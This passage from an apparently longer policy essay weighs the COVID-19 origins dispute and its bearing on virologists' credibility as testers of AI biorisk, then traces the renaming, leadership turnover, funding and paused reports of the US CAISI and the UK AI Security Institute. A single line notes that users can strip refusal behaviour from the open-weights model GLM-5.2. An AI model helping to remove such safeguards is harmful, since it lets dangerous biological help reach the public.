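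The second reassurance, which carried more scientific weight, came from "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. Kristian Andersen and four co-authors analysed the virus's genome and argued that nobody had deliberately engineered it. They also wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, cited the paper at a White House briefing in April. His institute is the part of NIH that funds much of the research on dangerous viruses.

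Congressional investigators later released many of the authors' private messages. On 31 January 2020, Andersen told Fauci that some features of the virus might look engineered. Fauci joined a conference call about this the next day. According to his diary, as described in NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026), a dozen researchers took part and only two spoke up for a natural origin. In early February, Andersen wrote to his co-authors that a laboratory escape was very likely, and one of them, Andrew Rambaut, worried about what would happen if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. In mid-April, a month after the paper came out, Andersen had still not fully ruled out that someone had grown the virus in a laboratory.

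Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told a House subcommittee in 2023 that new data, including the discovery of related coronaviruses in pangolins, had changed their minds, and that nobody had pressed them towards a conclusion. Scientists can reasonably change their minds about a new virus within six weeks. The April messages are harder to explain, since they suggest that at least one author was less certain than the paper he had just published implied. More cautious wording would have given critics much less to use in 2023, though it would have calmed fewer people in 2020.

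### NIH's money and the meaning of gain-of-function

Fauci's institute awarded EcoHealth a grant in 2014 to study the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people, and EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan institute. In 2023, the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth effectively. In January 2025, the department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. When NIH's leaders answered questions about Wuhan, they were also defending their own decisions, although none of this shows that American money paid for work on the virus that caused the pandemic.

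The angriest exchanges were about the definition of gain-of-function research. Broadly, the term means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, which includes a lot of ordinary microbiology. US policy has used narrower definitions. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily through the air among mammals. After that, it required special review only for work expected to produce enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

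In May 2021, Fauci told Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. That October, NIH told Congress about an experiment in the EcoHealth project in which mice given an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice given the original one. NIH said the result was unexpected, that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately, and that the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. In 2024, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told the House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not the regulatory sense.

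Fauci's denial was therefore defensible under the definition his agency used to make decisions, but false under the one many listeners would have had in mind. Each side could accuse the other of playing with words. The same could easily happen with "uplift". An AI company might deny that its model provides uplift, meaning that a determined person could have found the same help elsewhere, and a critic might later publish a transcript of the model helping with something dangerous. A description of what the testers did would be harder to discredit than a one-word denial.

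### Verdicts from Washington and Geneva

In its December 2024 final report, the Republican-led House subcommittee on the pandemic concluded that a laboratory leak was the most likely origin. Expert advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote in the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that they found no new data in that report, and that most of the relevant section was about how Andersen and his colleagues came to write their paper. The subcommittee had made its case largely by attacking the people who vouched for a natural origin. House Democrats published a reply that called both origins plausible.

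In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, announced that it considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. Intelligence analysts use that term when the information is scanty, fragmentary or questionable. According to press reports at the time, the agency's analysts had reinterpreted old intelligence and had no important new evidence. William Burns, the director under Joe Biden, had asked for the review. His successor under Trump, John Ratcliffe, who already believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory, released the result within days of taking office. Democrats could dismiss the finding as Ratcliffe's opinion and Republicans could reply that Burns had started the work, but neither could check because the CIA did not publish the assessment.

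US intelligence agencies had been divided over the virus's origin for years. In 2021, four favored a natural origin with low confidence and one favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, although all agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. Saying only that "US intelligence" supported one origin would have left out this disagreement.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the government's COVID-19 information websites with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025). The page's subtitle, "The True Origins of Covid-19", conveys more certainty than the CIA's low-confidence assessment. The page also accuses Fauci of prompting the "Proximal Origin" paper to push a preferred narrative. There is some support for the claim that he prompted it, since Andersen had named him in an email as one of three people who did, but the motive is the White House's inference.

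That June, WHO's advisory group reported that the available scientific data best supported a natural origin, but said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The group had no access to original raw data from any source. China refused to provide the Wuhan laboratories' staff health records and safety documents, and the US government did not grant WHO's request for the data behind its own agencies' assessments. The group's members were well qualified, but they could not be attesters in the strict sense because they had not seen the withheld evidence. The news agency IPS reports in *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) that many critics faulted the group for failing to break new ground, but it could hardly have done so without those records.

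The group was also less united than it first appeared. WHO (2025) thanked all 27 members in its news release but did not mention that Carlos Morel had resigned two weeks earlier, or that he and three other members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, had asked not to be listed as authors. According to a footnote in the full report, one of the remaining 23, Maria Guzman, objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. Another, the German virologist Christian Drosten, had signed the *Lancet* statement in 2020. A panel on coronaviruses would want someone with his expertise, and his presence doesn't show that the group was biased. But people who no longer believed the statement's signatories would not have regarded the group as entirely independent of them.

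### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, released documents that she said exposed Fauci's role in the intelligence agencies' work. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (2026), Fauci and experts he had chosen pushed the agencies to endorse a natural origin. If so, the agencies that favored a natural origin were partly repeating a few virologists, and anyone who treated the agencies and the virologists as separate sources was partly counting the same opinion twice. But intelligence analysts need experts to interpret a virus's genome, so contact with Fauci's experts does not prove manipulation. Gabbard's office was also defending a position. Its press release treats the laboratory leak as established, which goes well beyond the CIA's finding, and accuses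 Fauci of using tactics from "the deep state playbook".

Rand Paul published 1,141 pages of Fauci's diary notes the following month and said that Fauci had written one thing in private and told the country another. He cited a 26 January 2020 entry in which Fauci wrote that the market "was not the source, it was the amplifier". But NPR points out that Fauci added in the same entry that "somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans". Fauci had evidently ruled out the market as the source by then, but that does not mean he believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, suggested to NPR that he might have expressed less certainty to colleagues than to a frightened public. Her explanation is plausible, but his critics object to that difference between what he said in private and in public.

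Paul had already subpoenaed Fauci to testify before his committee at the end of July. At the hearing, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times, and in August the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt. Paul argues that Fauci lost the right when Biden pardoned him, while Fauci's lawyer calls the vote a political stunt, according to The Dispute Index's *Fauci takes the Fifth at Rand Paul's COVID hearing; contempt vote* (2026). Schwartz's *GOP Senate panel votes to refer Fauci for contempt* (2026) reports an accusation that Republican lawmakers had "openly acknowledged" wanting Fauci to perjure himself. His silence is weak evidence of anything if an innocent man facing hostile questioners would also have kept quiet, though Paul's supporters presumably think an innocent man would have answered.

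In the clearest finding of misconduct, David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty in August to conspiring to defraud the United States. NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026) reports that prosecutors had accused him of using personal email to hide exchanges about coronavirus research. They did not charge Fauci in the case. Morens's guilt gives people a reason to doubt that NIH's public records from the period are complete, though it has no direct bearing on where the virus came from.

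Meanwhile, 23 of the original members of WHO's advisory group restated their conclusion that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Their article, *COVID's origins*, appeared in *Nature*, which had lost a lot of trust among Trump supporters by endorsing Biden.

### The scientific case on each side

Supporters of a market origin start with the earliest patients. Goodrum says that the genetic data link all the initial cases to the Huanan Seafood Market and none to the Wuhan institute. Two early lineages of the virus were present at the market, along with live animals that could catch it. Genetic traces later confirmed that the market had sold several wild species that WHO's group considers possible carriers. The virus that caused the 2002–2004 SARS outbreak probably also reached people through the wildlife trade.

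Nobody has found an infected animal, which weakens this case. Officials cleared the market before anyone could test the live animals. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2, from bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. WHO's group accepts that the market was important in the early spread but considers it unproven that the virus first infected people there. Someone could have brought the virus in from elsewhere. Doctors may also have found more cases near the market partly because they looked there.

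The case for a laboratory origin starts with the pandemic's location. It began in Wuhan, hundreds of miles from where scientists had found the virus's closest relatives, and the city is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses. The White House adds that the institute did gain-of-function work with inadequate safety precautions and that some of its researchers fell ill in the autumn of 2019. Supporters also cite a 2018 proposal by EcoHealth and its partners, including scientists in Wuhan, to study and modify bat coronaviruses. The US defence agency they applied to rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that anyone did the work anyway.

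The virus also has an unusual feature, called a furin cleavage site, that helps it infect human cells. The White House says this is "not found in nature". That is wrong if it means coronaviruses in general, but none of the virus's closest known relatives has one. WHO's group found no scientific evidence that favored deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination. Garry argues that no laboratory, including the Wuhan institute, had a virus similar enough to be turned into SARS-CoV-2, but he can know only about viruses that laboratories have disclosed.

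If the two lineages of the virus passed from animals to people separately, a lab accident becomes much less likely, because it would have had to happen twice and reach the same market both times. The White House maintains that all cases go back to a single introduction into humans, which would mean the lineages split after people were already infected.

China's secrecy is poor evidence for either theory. The government has withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, as well as information about the laboratories and the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets. It would have a motive to hide the cause whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or the wildlife trade, so its secrecy may be about equally likely under both theories (a likelihood ratio close to 1). China has also suggested a third theory, that the virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad, but WHO's group found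 no new support for it.

A 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found that most experts favored a natural origin. On average, they put its probability at about 77% and that of a research accident at about 21%. Their estimates show much more doubt about a natural origin than the two reassurances published in 2020 seemed to.

### What Americans believe about the origin

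Most Americans disagree with most virologists about where COVID-19 came from. In a June 2021 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and Politico, 52% said the virus came from a laboratory and 28% said it came from an infected animal. Majorities of both Republicans (59%) and Democrats (52%) said it came from a laboratory. Bob Blendon, who designed the poll, had expected Democrats to reject an idea that Trump had promoted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*.

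In March 2023, 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought a laboratory origin was definitely or probably true (YouGov, 2023). The gap between the parties had grown from seven points to 32, though part of the increase may come from the change of pollster and wording. Among all adults, the share was 66%, up from 59% in YouGov's poll two years earlier. By May 2025, after the CIA's announcement and the White House page, the share had fallen to 57%, according to Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio.

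The intelligence agencies may not have changed many minds. The Washington Times (2023) credits new assessments by the FBI and the Energy Department with swaying the public, citing a rise in belief in a laboratory origin from 47% to 52% in TIPP Insights polls. But YouGov had found similar levels of belief before the Energy Department's assessment became public.

The May 2025 poll also asked how much people trusted what the US government says about the origins of COVID-19. About 60% had little or no trust, including 55% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans. Republicans were this distrustful even though the government's account by then matched what most of them already believed. The two parties may have had opposite reasons for their distrust, with some Republicans thinking of Fauci and Democrats thinking of Trump.

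### Whether origin beliefs reduce trust in scientists

The timing gives little support to the idea that Republicans lost trust in scientists because they believed in a laboratory leak. In mid-2021 the parties held similar views about the origin, but by that December they were about 25 points apart in Pew's measure of confidence in scientists. Democrats' answers also count against the idea. More than half of them believed in a laboratory origin in 2023, while at least 86% had confidence in scientists throughout the period. If both polls are roughly right, about four in ten Democrats or more must have held both views.

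Republicans may still have drawn a different lesson from the same belief. Someone who thinks the virus came from an accident at a Chinese laboratory can blame only China, or can also think that American scientists paid for the work and lied about it. The second view seems far more likely to damage trust, but the usual poll question about the origin does not measure it.

People who suspect wrongdoing over COVID-19 tend to be suspicious of other things. Rasmussen Reports (2026) found that 59% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that the pandemic was part of a secret plan by global elites to reduce the world's population. Of those who thought it very likely, 66% believed that COVID-19 vaccines were promoted to help drug companies make money. The question is heavily loaded, and it is about a deliberate plan rather than a laboratory accident. But the result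 illustrates why a correlation between beliefs about the pandemic's origin and distrust would be weak evidence that those beliefs caused the distrust. Distrust could lead someone to suspect a laboratory, or a general tendency to suspect powerful people could produce both.

An experiment could separate these. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to read the private messages of the scientists who wrote "Proximal Origin" and others to read something neutral about the same scientists, then ask everyone how much they trust virologists. Zhang used a similar method to study *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden. A third group could read only about the laboratory's safety record, to distinguish the effect of the supposed accident from that of the supposed cover-up.

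### Whether a field should judge its own risks

Critics of virology argue that agreement among virologists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to lose. Virologists could lose money, prestige and the freedom to choose their experiments if the public concluded that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. Yet they also review each other's grants and papers, advise the government on which experiments are too dangerous, and explain the risks to journalists. Paul has introduced a bill that would let an independent board block federal funding for risky life-science research, so that the agency that wants to fund an experiment would no longer decide whether it is safe.

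Virologists and their defenders reply that very few other people can read a viral genome or tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one that sounds alarming. A board of outsiders would need advice, probably from virologists. Outsiders can also make serious mistakes. WHO's group examined a book-length argument for a laboratory origin and found misunderstandings and confused terms in every main part of the theory.

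Both arguments have force, but they are about different things, since a government can separate responsibilities and still use experts. In the 1970s, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The new regulator still employed nuclear engineers, but its job did not include promoting the industry. A similar body for biology could employ virologists who had stopped applying for NIH grants. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because they might still have friends in the field or hope to return to it.

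Virologists don't all think alike, either. In May 2021, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for both natural and laboratory origins to be taken seriously. One was Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute. Another was the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who later led a study identifying the market as the early centre of the outbreak. Since he had publicly asked for a proper investigation of the laboratory, his conclusion should count for more than the same one from a signatory of the *Lancet* statement. There is little sign that the public gave it more weight, perhaps because few people knew who he was or what he had said earlier. Belief in a laboratory origin was higher in 2023 than before his study.

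### Virologists who warn about AI and virologists who reassure

Suppose the origins dispute convinced a Republican that virologists play down the dangers of biology. A virologist who said that an AI model could not help an amateur make a dangerous virus would hardly persuade this Republican, but one who called the model dangerous would be going against the bias the Republican expects. Virologists who warn about AI could therefore convince both this Republican and someone who considers virologists neutral, while those who offer reassurance would convince only the person who considers them neutral.

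Whether people believe virologists about AI biorisk depends on what they think virologists stand to gain. A warning about AI could hurt virologists, because models learn from published research and a frightened government might restrict what scientists can publish. But it could also bring in money for biodefence and turn attention from laboratories to technology companies. Someone who blames a laboratory for the pandemic may therefore see virologists' warnings about chatbots as self-serving. Reassurance can raise the same suspicion. When a virologist says that novices lack practical skill, a suspicious listener may hear a defence of open publication, though the virologist may only be reporting what Hong and colleagues found in their eight-week trial.

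Some people may have drawn the harsher conclusion that virologists say whatever suits them. Neither a warning nor a reassurance from virologists would then persuade these people much. Polls on the origin of COVID-19 don't show how many people think this way, and that number would matter a great deal to anyone choosing virologists to vouch for an AI test.

Virologists who take on the job could learn from the mistakes of 2020. A joint statement would be more persuasive if its signatories had disagreed about COVID-19 and if they disclosed their funding before a journalist or campaign group did. They should also assume that their emails will become public. A tester who privately thinks there is a one in five chance that a model is dangerous, but publicly calls the danger implausible, may calm people for a year or two. Once the private estimate came out, though, people would find the next reassurance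 much harder to believe.

NIH funds the research that a warning about AI might restrict, and it belongs to the government's taskforce on AI and national security. It has been under new political control since 2025. Trump's choice as director, Jay Bhattacharya, was a prominent critic of Fauci, so Republicans who distrusted the old leadership may listen to the new one, while Democrats may wonder whether NIH scientists can speak freely. An NIH official and a university virologist could therefore make the same statement about the same AI model and be disbelieved by supporters of different parties.

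## What the renaming of the US and UK AI institutes changed

NIH was widely known long before its leadership changed in 2025, but the US testing centre was barely a year old and little known when the same administration took it over. The centre has had three names since 2023, and the UK institute, founded the same year, has had two. Both governments removed the word "safety" from the names in 2025 but kept biological weapons in the institutes' work. The changes that matter most to the US centre's credibility came in 2026, when it lost two directors, officials restricted its reports, and its staff moved closer to the White House.

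### The British renaming

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the UK institute, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the AI Security Institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

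Ministers presented the UK institute's renaming both as a new direction and as no change. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

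Hogarth was right that the institute had worked on weapons and other security risks from the beginning. But Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it had also examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. The government therefore narrowed the institute's remit, but the change did not affect biology.

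Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body, though he cited no survey. A 2023 government poll had found widespread worry about AI and biological weapons, which gives him some support, but that worry is not evidence that people wanted the institute to stop studying bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

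Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Someone could share his objection to what the institute had stopped examining and still believe what it says about viruses. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, raised an objection that applies more directly to claims about danger. She feared officials would give AI systems superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and clear them for defence use too early, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

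When the UK government announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. A separate government unit negotiated the deal, and there is no sign that the deal influenced any test. But a suspicious listener could reasonably expect a government that hopes to use a company's product to be inclined to say it is safe.

Meyer also thought that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told a summit in Paris that week that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and both countries had refused to sign the summit's declaration. The timing is consistent with Meyer's view, but Meyer doesn't report anyone in the British government giving this as a reason for the renaming.

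In July 2026, a new prime minister broke up the AI Security Institute's parent department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the department had made sense. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would fit its old name just as well.

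### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In February 2025, before the US institute was renamed, Fortune (2025) covered reports of heavy staff cuts at NIST that would affect the institute. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would cost the country its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the centre stayed within NIST and kept the job of testing for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

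Lutnick's statement doesn't define "demonstrable". The word may be meant to exclude more speculative dangers, such as people losing control of AI. It is an awkward standard for biology, where a direct trial would be illegal. It would exclude biological risk, which is on Lutnick's own list, unless it is read loosely enough to admit the substitute tests that researchers already use.

Two other duties matter for trust. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government, and it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The second duty gives it some reason to avoid publishing a finding that European regulators could use against an American company.

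On paper, the two institutes' duties on biological weapons were much more alike than their new names suggest. Someone who knew only the names would probably guess that the British institute looked for threats and the American one promoted an industry.

### Two directors leave

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director, then removed him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that he was forced out after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

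A recent Anthropic employee who judges Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest, so the White House had a respectable reason to object. But the usual remedy is for the person to stand aside from decisions about their old employer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety.)

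Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July. A department official said that everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later said the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence is much stronger for Burns. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head and still held the post in November, although officials had expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

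### The pause on publishing

The centre gained access to more models that spring, but the public learned less about its work. In May, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

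On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order aimed at the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). If the pause covered all the centre's model reviews, as the report implied, it also held back any findings about biology, even though the order was about hacking.

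One objection came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asks the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supports the NSA's role but argues that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

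During the pause, the centre still published assessments of two Chinese models in July: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But its reports had become narrower. In August, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the centre no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which the administration had assigned it to study in its own AI plan. He also asked for the reasons behind the directors' departures, the missing documents and the blocked reports, and requested an answer by 1 September.

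Lawmakers can't count on getting an answer. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so it doesn't show that officials are hiding anything about the centre in particular.

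The department also weakened its scientific integrity policy, which might have protected the centre's findings. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), on 19 August the department removed the policy's ban on political interference and its commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data. The letter is mainly about census and economic figures, but the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among the agencies whose work it considers at risk. Scientists who object to interference now have less written policy to cite, though the change doesn't prove that anyone has altered a test result.

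### A third name

By early October, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and officials have applied it widely. NIST's general page about AI, for example, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

The second renaming changed almost nothing in the centre's remit. NIST's current list of the centre's duties is nearly word for word Lutnick's list from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and biosecurity still among the demonstrable risks. But the new name could mislead people who know that researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. They might not realize that the centre tests ordinary commercial chatbots.

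The American centre may get a fourth name. In June, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would bring its name close to the British one. The public would also have another name to learn, and most people had never heard of the centre under its first three.

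### Money, staff and legal footing

U.S. House members (2026) said the centre receives $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion budget, or about half of 1%. The British institute receives about eight times as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it counts a federal loan that raises the American figure to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

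| | US testing centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (2023), CAISI (June 2025), CAISSI (autumn 2026) | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| Work on biology | Biosecurity is a named "demonstrable risk" | Biological weapons are a named priority |
| Work dropped from the remit | "Safety" in general, though tests for security risks continue | Bias and freedom of speech |
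| Parent body | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Model reports since June 2026 | Restricted, with two on Chinese models in July | Continuing |

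The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but feared that the wrong figure could hold up the bill.

Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a director from dismissal or a report from delay, which were the problems in 2026. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department. They argue that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's two roles conflicted.

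### What each body has published about biology

In late 2024, under their original names, the two institutes published joint tests of American models' abilities, including biological ones. Reports since then from the American centre, CAISI, have been less informative about biology. Its November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking listed hacking, software, science and mathematics as the areas tested. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and the UK institute covered only hacking.

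CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports how often several models answered sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so a model that gave useless instructions would score as badly as one that gave correct instructions. The results therefore show how well the models refuse, not how much uplift they give. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its tendency to refuse.

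The same report gives less detail about the centre's biology test than about the equivalent hacking test. The hacking test had 30 requests, on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences. The description of the biology test is two sentences long and doesn't give the number of questions. The subject matter may well justify some of this secrecy, but the number of questions would hardly help an attacker.

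Some related work has appeared by other routes. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, which had chosen the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best models got about 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could have harmful uses. The partnership dates from February 2025, so this work has continued under all three names. NIST's draft guidance on uplift tests followed in November. It covers methods and doesn't report what any particular model can do.

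The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, goes further, describing models that outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That is closer to a finding about uplift, but still far from showing that a novice could make a weapon. The AI Security Institute was still publishing test results in July 2026, on hacking. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit the American centre with any. The American centre may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only inside the government.

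Anyone who wants the US centre's assessment of whether a current American model could help make a biological weapon therefore has very little information. What they should infer from the centre's silence depends on the reason for it. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious risk at 20%, knows that the centre has tested the model, and assumes the 90% and 10% rates used earlier for an accurate tester. If officials withhold every report, the silence gives the listener no information about the risk. If they withhold 80% of alarming findings but only 20% of reassuring ones, silence is nearly three times as likely when the risk is serious, and the listener should raise their estimate from 20% to about 42%. The administration could prevent that inference by publishing a rule about which reports it withholds and why.

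### Closeness to the White House

In October 2026, the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information. By November, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

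Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings, on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The critics have no example of an altered finding, but Burns's removal and the pause on reports show that political officials were willing to decide who ran the centre and what it published.

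Others argue that the centre needs powerful backers, and Transformer's account of a dispute earlier in 2026 supports them. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government imposed export controls on them, but its results had little influence. The president's advisers and business allies fought over the decision among themselves. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the centre, and even perfect independence would be of little use if everyone ignored it. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

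The hopeful view has already been partly tested. The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. In the following months the centre reached agreements with three more companies, but it also lost two directors and its reports were paused. Its regular budget was still $10 million in November. White House involvement may not have caused all of this, and more money could still come, but so far the harm to the centre's independence is easier to see than the benefits.

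British experience suggests that closeness to government alone isn't the problem. The UK institute belongs to the department that serves the prime minister, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer credits it with more influence across government than its American counterpart, and it still publishes. A future prime minister could presumably stop its reports too. Outsiders can check whether a body keeps releasing findings that the government would rather not see.

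Political control also changes what people expect the American centre to say. Trump has mostly favoured leaving AI companies alone, so people may expect the centre to lean towards reassurance. A warning about an American model would then be unusually persuasive, if officials let the centre publish it. Anthropic is an exception because the administration has clashed with the company. People could see a warning about Claude as punishment, and might find reassurance about Claude more convincing than reassurance about a rival's model.

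### Whether either renaming affected trust

Nobody appears to have measured how either renaming affected trust. Kyle's letter says the change matches public expectations, and the British press release predicts that the institute will "boost public confidence in AI", but neither offers data. Public confidence in AI would also be a strange way to judge an institute that tests AI, because its honest findings might lower that confidence.

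The closest evidence comes from two AI Policy Institute polls on making the US centre permanent. At most, they suggest that Republicans became more supportive of it after the first renaming. Neither poll covers the third name.

The names probably matter most to people who know nothing else about the two bodies. They may picture cautious scientists when they hear "Safety Institute" and industry advocates when they hear "Innovation". Legislators and specialists can judge the bodies on more than their names, and their complaints in 2026 were about directors, money and missing reports. An experiment could separate the effect of the name from the effect of knowing more about the US centre by attributing the same test result to it under each of its names, and by telling only some participants that its staff report to the White House.

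## Security agencies compared with health agencies

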